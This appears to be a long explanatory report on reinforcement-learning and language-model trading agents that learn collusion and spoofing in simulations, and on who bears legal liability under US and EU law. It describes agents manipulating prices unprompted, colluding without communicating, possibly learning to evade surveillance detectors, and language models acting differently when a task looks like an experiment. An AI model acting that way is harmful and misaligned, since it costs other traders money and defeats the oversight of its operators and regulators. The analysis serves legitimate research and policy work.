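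Suppose good news raises a share's true value from 100 to 102. Two planning agents buy heavily and push the price to 103. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to 106. The agents sell to them as the price climbs, and it eventually falls back to 102. The numbers are invented, but Goldstein reports this pattern, in which the agents amplify a real change in value and then unwind their positions together. The same scheme can work in reverse, with a price that falls too far.

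This is harder to sustain than simply trading less. Once the price reaches 106, each agent has an incentive to sell first, so a plan that suited both at the start no longer does. An agent that does not buy at the beginning is also hard to punish, because without a bubble there are no later profits to take away. According to Dou, the agents still found strategies that solved both problems, without communicating, by using a more elaborate price trigger. The simpler Q-learners did not produce this pattern.

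The result depends on strong feedback trading and on victims who, like Byrd's order-book readers, keep responding while they lose money. But trend-following is common in real markets, and trend-followers who lose money in one bubble may profit from ordinary price trends, so their losses might not drive them away quickly.

### Market makers and mixed types of agent

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo found that Q-learning market makers, too, could end up with prices above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues point out that these programs are stateless, meaning they do not take past prices into account. They therefore cannot punish a rival for undercutting them, so their wide spreads must have some other cause, such as imperfect learning.

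Unlike Q-learners, language models already know something about business before the first round. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a Q-learner in a pricing game. In one version the Q-learner's strategy was frozen, and in the other it kept learning. The researchers ran each version ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. The pair never reached sustained collusion, even though the language model's written output in the frozen version suggested it was trying to keep prices stable. Ten runs is a small number, and the game involved products rather than securities, but the study casts doubt on results from studies in which every agent is the same type.

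*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) finds that collusion can increase when firms have unequal pricing technology. But *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) cites evidence that more advanced algorithms beat Q-learning without colluding. If that holds in trading, firms have a good reason to abandon Q-learning, the kind of program that colludes most readily.

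### Slow learning and the number of rivals

Dou and colleagues' agents needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted a millisecond, that would take between just under six hours and about eight and a half years of trading days. Calvano and colleagues also noted that millions of interactions can take place in financial markets within days or hours. But a live agent would not see a share's true value every millisecond. It would have to learn from later prices, which are a much noisier guide.

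Newer methods may let algorithms learn to collude sooner. The algorithms in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) use each experience to improve their estimates for similar prices as well, instead of correcting a single table entry. In some runs, they learned to collude much faster than the programs of Calvano and colleagues.

Firms can also train their agents in a simulator before deploying them. To test how well this would work, Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners. Δ immediately fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old partner. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes another experiment in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the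 market. Prior training seems to save time, but agents still have to learn to collude once they are in the market.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies have only two competitors. In the pricing simulations, Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.60 when an extra firm kept entering and leaving. Dou and colleagues tested up to nine speculators and found that collusion generally weakened as the number grew. Popular shares attract far more than nine traders, though only a few firms may have the same information at the same moment.

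### Whether the simulations describe real markets

Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, made a broader criticism from computer science, arguing that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems machine learning meets in practice. Real programs might struggle to understand each other, communicate or commit to cooperation. Dorner thought it was probably too early to change antitrust law for self-learning programs, but saw no fundamental barrier to their learning to cooperate.

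Some of this has dated, because programs are far more capable than they were in 2021, and Dou and colleagues have since shown that agents can collude with noisy prices and private information, without understanding one another. The point about simple markets still holds, because the agents in that study face one asset at a time, a fixed group of rivals and conditions that never change, and they can explore for millions of periods without going bankrupt.

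Goldstein is less worried about whether the results apply to real markets. In experiments on people, researchers have to ask whether their subjects would behave the same way outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that AI agents do not distinguish between the two settings, so the results are "quite credible" for real markets.

The word "credible" is a better description of the agent than of the market. A Q-learner with the same table and inputs will place the same order in a simulator and on an exchange. But what it learns depends on its surroundings, and Dou and colleagues' experiments show how much. More noise leads to over-pruning instead of price triggers, having fewer information-insensitive investors prevents price triggers entirely, and adding speculators reduces the gains. The argument is also weaker for language models, which read a description of their task and may respond differently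 if it looks like an experiment.

There is some evidence from real markets outside finance. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose gradually after pricing algorithms became widespread, as expected if the programs were learning. A similar study of trading would need the missing data on firms' algorithms.

In the slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) says only that AI experiments are "less subject" to such concerns, which is easier to defend. In their paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji are more cautious still, presenting the work as a proof of concept and calling for simulations fitted to real market data. The most useful quantities to estimate first would be the amount of noise and the share of investors who ignore news, since these largely determine which of the two routes to collusion is possible.

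## Who is liable when nobody intended the manipulation

Suppose a firm trains a trading agent to maximise profit and tests it in good faith, and the agent behaves well in the tests. A month after launch, it learns to spoof with large bids. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knows about it, and other traders lose money. The firm's liability depends on what the agent trades, which country's law applies, and what the staff did once they had reason to suspect manipulation.

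### Spoofing in US futures markets

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures trading, has banned spoofing by name since 2010. It defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the act, issued guidance that recklessness is not enough to violate the ban, so a trader who recklessly floods the order book with orders and then cancels them has not spoofed.

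A Q-learner that has learned to cancel its false bids has something resembling this intent, but the act applies to persons, meaning people and organisations, and a program is neither. A company is responsible for what its employees and others do on its behalf. In the example, however, none of them intended to cancel the bids, so there is no intent to attribute to the company.

In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal case under the US anti-spoofing law. Coscia traded with software, and his programmer testified that he had asked for orders that would work as decoys. The trading records supported this. On the Chicago exchange, about 36 per cent of his small orders were filled, compared with 0.08 per cent of his large ones. A learning agent could leave an equally lopsided record without anyone having asked for decoys, so no programmer could testify to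 such an instruction. The prosecutor would still have to prove that a person intended the manipulation.

The CFTC also has a broader rule against manipulative and deceptive devices, under which recklessness is enough. Courts define recklessness narrowly, roughly as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the trader must have seen the danger. The firm in the example probably would not meet that standard, but a firm that watched its agent spoof in a simulator and launched it anyway might.

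### Spoofing in US securities markets

For shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on general bans on manipulation and fraud, including sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act. Section 9(a)(2) requires a purpose of inducing others to trade. Section 10(b) requires scienter, a guilty state of mind that the Supreme Court described in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts generally also accept recklessness, but not mere carelessness.

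One route, Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, requires only negligence. It bans any course of business that operates as a fraud on a purchaser, and the Supreme Court held in 1980 that the SEC need not prove scienter under it. An agent that props up the price and then sells to misled buyers fits those words fairly well. An agent that pushes the price down with false offers so that it can buy cheaply harms sellers, whom the section does not mention. It is also unclear whether a court would apply the section to a strategy that nobody designed.

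### The two European offences

EU law makes market manipulation both an administrative offence, for which regulators impose fines, and a criminal one. The Market Abuse Regulation creates the administrative offence. Its Article 12 covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and expressly includes orders and cancellations by algorithms. This part of the article does not mention intent, whereas the part on spreading false information applies only to someone who knew or ought to have known that the information was false. The drafters evidently left intent out of the first part on purpose.

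The criminal offence comes from a separate 2014 directive, which requires member states to punish manipulation at least when it is serious and intentional. A company can be liable if a manager's poor supervision made the crime possible, but only if a person under the company's authority committed it. The spoofing agent's owner could therefore face a heavy fine in a country where prosecutors had nobody to charge.

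The regulation requires the maximum fine for a company to be at least €15 million or 15 per cent of its annual turnover. The European Court of Human Rights held in a 2014 Italian manipulation case that penalties on this scale can count as criminal under human rights law. A firm that had taken care could therefore argue that a regulator should have to show at least some fault.

### When the agents collude

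Liability is much harder to establish if two firms' agents learn to keep spreads wide. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Article 101 of the EU treaty requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", a looser term for firms knowingly cooperating instead of facing the risks of competition. Agents that learn independently meet neither requirement. European judges also accept that a firm may adapt intelligently to its rivals' conduct, and the US Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful.

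The price-trigger strategies that Dou, Goldstein and Ji found in their simulations would probably be lawful under this distinction. Each agent responds to a public price, and the firms haven't communicated with each other. Over-pruned agents are even further from an agreement, since they don't respond to each other's deviations.

Liability can depend heavily on evidence of communication, as a case involving Nasdaq dealers shows. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that the dealers rarely quoted many large stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. The pattern alone was not enough to establish whether the dealers had agreed to do this. The Justice Department later obtained recordings of traders pressing traders at other firms not to undercut them. Learning agents could produce the same spreads without leaving any such recordings.

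Firms would be more exposed to liability if they agreed to buy the same program because it kept spreads wide. In Europe, the Market Abuse Regulation might also apply, since it covers orders that hold a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". That seems to fit agents that inflate a bubble together better than two market makers quoting honest but unattractive prices. In either case, the regulator would need an estimate of the normal price.

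### The argument that intent and causation fail

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) makes the best-known case that existing law cannot deal with agents that discover manipulation without instruction and that even their developers cannot fully explain or predict. In a summary of the paper, Azzutti and Stiehl wrote that rules based on intent and causation "can arguably cease to function" when such agents trade. Gina-Gail Fletcher's *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) makes a similar argument about US law.

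The argument about intent is convincing for the US spoofing ban and the European criminal offence. It is much weaker for the European administrative offence, which depends on the signal an order sends.

Exchange records can show that the firm's account placed the bid and that the price then rose, even if the program is opaque. It is harder to prove that a particular human mistake caused the harm. The agent may have learned to spoof because of the reward its designer chose, an unusual week of trading, or a rival's software that happened to respond to large bids. A trader who sues for negligence may have to show, without access to the model, that better testing would have prevented the spoofing. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume this kind of link in some AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

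In later work, Azzutti turned from how the offence is defined to how it is enforced, and argued that EU law does not credibly deter manipulation by AI. A ban based on effects will not deter much if regulators seldom detect those effects. With Ringe and Stiehl, he has also proposed regulating trading AI at every stage from design and training to retirement. That approach suits a program that keeps learning, since a test before launch is a poor guide to a strategy the program learns a month later.

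### What the firm and its managers still answer for

In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) argued that a manager who chooses a highly complex, opaque model over a simpler one is responsible for any trouble the extra complexity causes. In his view, the manager is not excused if the model departs from a simplified explanation of how it works. Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, but he was giving his own views.

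Hall wanted firms to test agents in simulated markets that contain other learning agents, limit their losses, and keep a human overseer with a kill switch. He also suggested training agents on the regulatory rule book, repeating the training so they do not forget it, and checking that an agent has not simply learned to avoid getting caught. He thought regulators or exchanges could require the rule-book training, but doubted this was necessary because managers are already responsible for their algorithms' compliance.

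EU rules on algorithmic trading already require firms to test an algorithm before launch and before any substantial update, review their systems every year, and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once. Firms must also use automated surveillance to check their own trading for signs of manipulation. Azzutti and Stiehl note that the law, at least on paper, requires algorithms to be predictable, controllable and explainable. A firm that cannot explain its agent may therefore be in breach even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

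US regulators can also penalise a broker without showing that anybody meant to disrupt the market. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls under its market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. Knight's orders came from a malfunction, not manipulation, but a regulator could use the same rule against a broker that let a spoofing agent run without suitable checks.

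The firm's position also changes once it receives a warning about its agent. Suppose its surveillance system flags the agent on day 10, a manager reads the alert, and the agent keeps spoofing until day 40. The firm can say it did not know about the spoofing before the alert, but the manager then knowingly let it continue for thirty days, which is at least good evidence of recklessness and perhaps of intent. Basing liability only on what a firm knew would reward firms for not looking, so this approach works only if they also have a duty to monitor their agents.

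### What the reply leaves open

Hall's principle is stricter than the law on individual managers. In Britain, a regulator can penalise a senior manager for a breach in his or her area only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who tested carefully has a defence even if a breach still happened. Under US law, the firm might not be liable for the spoofing in that case either.

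There is no settled standard for careful testing. The guided agents in Byrd's simulation had very low detector scores but made profits that honest trading may not explain. A firm could present scores like those in good faith, and an opposing expert could say that the profits should have made the firm suspicious.

A penalty for poor controls may also be smaller than one for manipulation, and it often won't give the traders who lost money a claim of their own.

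A duty to supervise trading agents hardly helps against collusion. Such a duty normally requires firms to prevent breaches of the law, and if agents that learn independently may lawfully keep spreads wide, their owners have no breach to prevent. Testing for collusion is also difficult, because the behaviour depends on another firm's agent, which a firm cannot run in its own simulator.

Retail trading divides responsibility among more parties. The customer chooses the agent and gives it instructions but cannot inspect it, the developer trains the underlying model but does not trade, and the broker passes on the orders. Robinhood's terms put the trading risk on the customer and, according to Finder, let the AI provider's terms govern customer data once the provider receives it. Terms that assign trading risk can settle whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but not whether the broker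 has met its own duties to the market.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What an authority or claimant must prove | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Effect-based offence | The orders were likely to mislead | Any firm whose orders mislead, however careful it was |
| Negligence | Reasonable care would have prevented the harm | Careless firms, and claimants who need evidence about the model |
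| Strict liability | The firm's agent caused the harm | Every firm that uses such agents |
| Duty to test and log | A test or record is missing | All firms, before any harm occurs |
| Mandatory detector | The firm had no detector or ignored its alerts | All firms, and honest traders whom it flags |
| Market-wide kill switch | Trading has met the conditions for a halt | Everyone in the market |

Strict liability would solve the problem of the careful but unlucky firm, but how well it deterred manipulation would depend on how much the firm had to pay. Byrd's unconstrained agent made $61,764 a day, while the order-book readers lost about $7.0 million a day. If a regulator caught one such day in 20, it would have to take more than $1.2 million for each day caught to make spoofing unprofitable. Repaying only that day's profit would fall far short. Compensating the readers in full for each day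 caught would cost the firm an average of $350,000 a day over all 20 days, nearly six times its daily profit. But full compensation would exceed the damage to the market as a whole, because most of the money the readers lost went to other traders.

Liability works by giving the firm a reason to change the agent's reward, restrict the available actions or switch the agent off.

An effect-based offence does not require proof of intent, but it risks catching honest market makers. Good records would help to distinguish them from spoofers. If a firm had to keep each version of its model, along with the reward formula and training data, an investigator could retrain a copy that was unable to cancel orders. If the copy no longer placed the large bids, that would suggest the original placed them only because it could cancel them. This test would help to show whether the bids were meant to be cancelled,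 though it would not prove intent in the traditional sense. It would also require a lot of storage and computing, which would burden small firms most.

An agent that trains against a mandatory detector may learn to evade it. Firms could reduce that danger by keeping a second detector that they never use in training. Exchanges or regulators would have to detect collusion, because they can see several firms' orders together.

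In June, Breeden raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a market meltdown. Nobody would need to establish fault first. But an agent that takes three extra cents a share from other traders, or a pair of agents that keeps the spread slightly wide, would never trigger it.

### Where the authorities stand in late 2026

Breeden also said that the Bank's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything an agent does. She thought more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability might be needed. In the Reuters report *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers presented this as a possible shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. The speech is less specific than the headline. On trading,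 Breeden discussed agents that all react in the same way or drift from their objectives, and mentioned liability only in connection with payments.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November in a speech listed as "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

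The Financial Policy Committee also sees unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee was discussing agents that act for consumers, not professional trading. It has asked for stronger safeguards as firms give agents more authority. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, only 2 per cent of respondents had deployed agents with broad autonomy, so there is still some time to write the rules.

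In the US, Foster, Sherman and five colleagues (2026) wrote to the SEC in June to ask what liability AI developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors. They also asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and whether the SEC has analysed particular models' ability to comply with the ban on manipulation. The last of their 13 questions was whether Congress needs to change the law. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

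The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, found no public reply as of 13 August. Neither the letter nor Breeden's speech cites an enforcement case over manipulation that an agent learned on its own.
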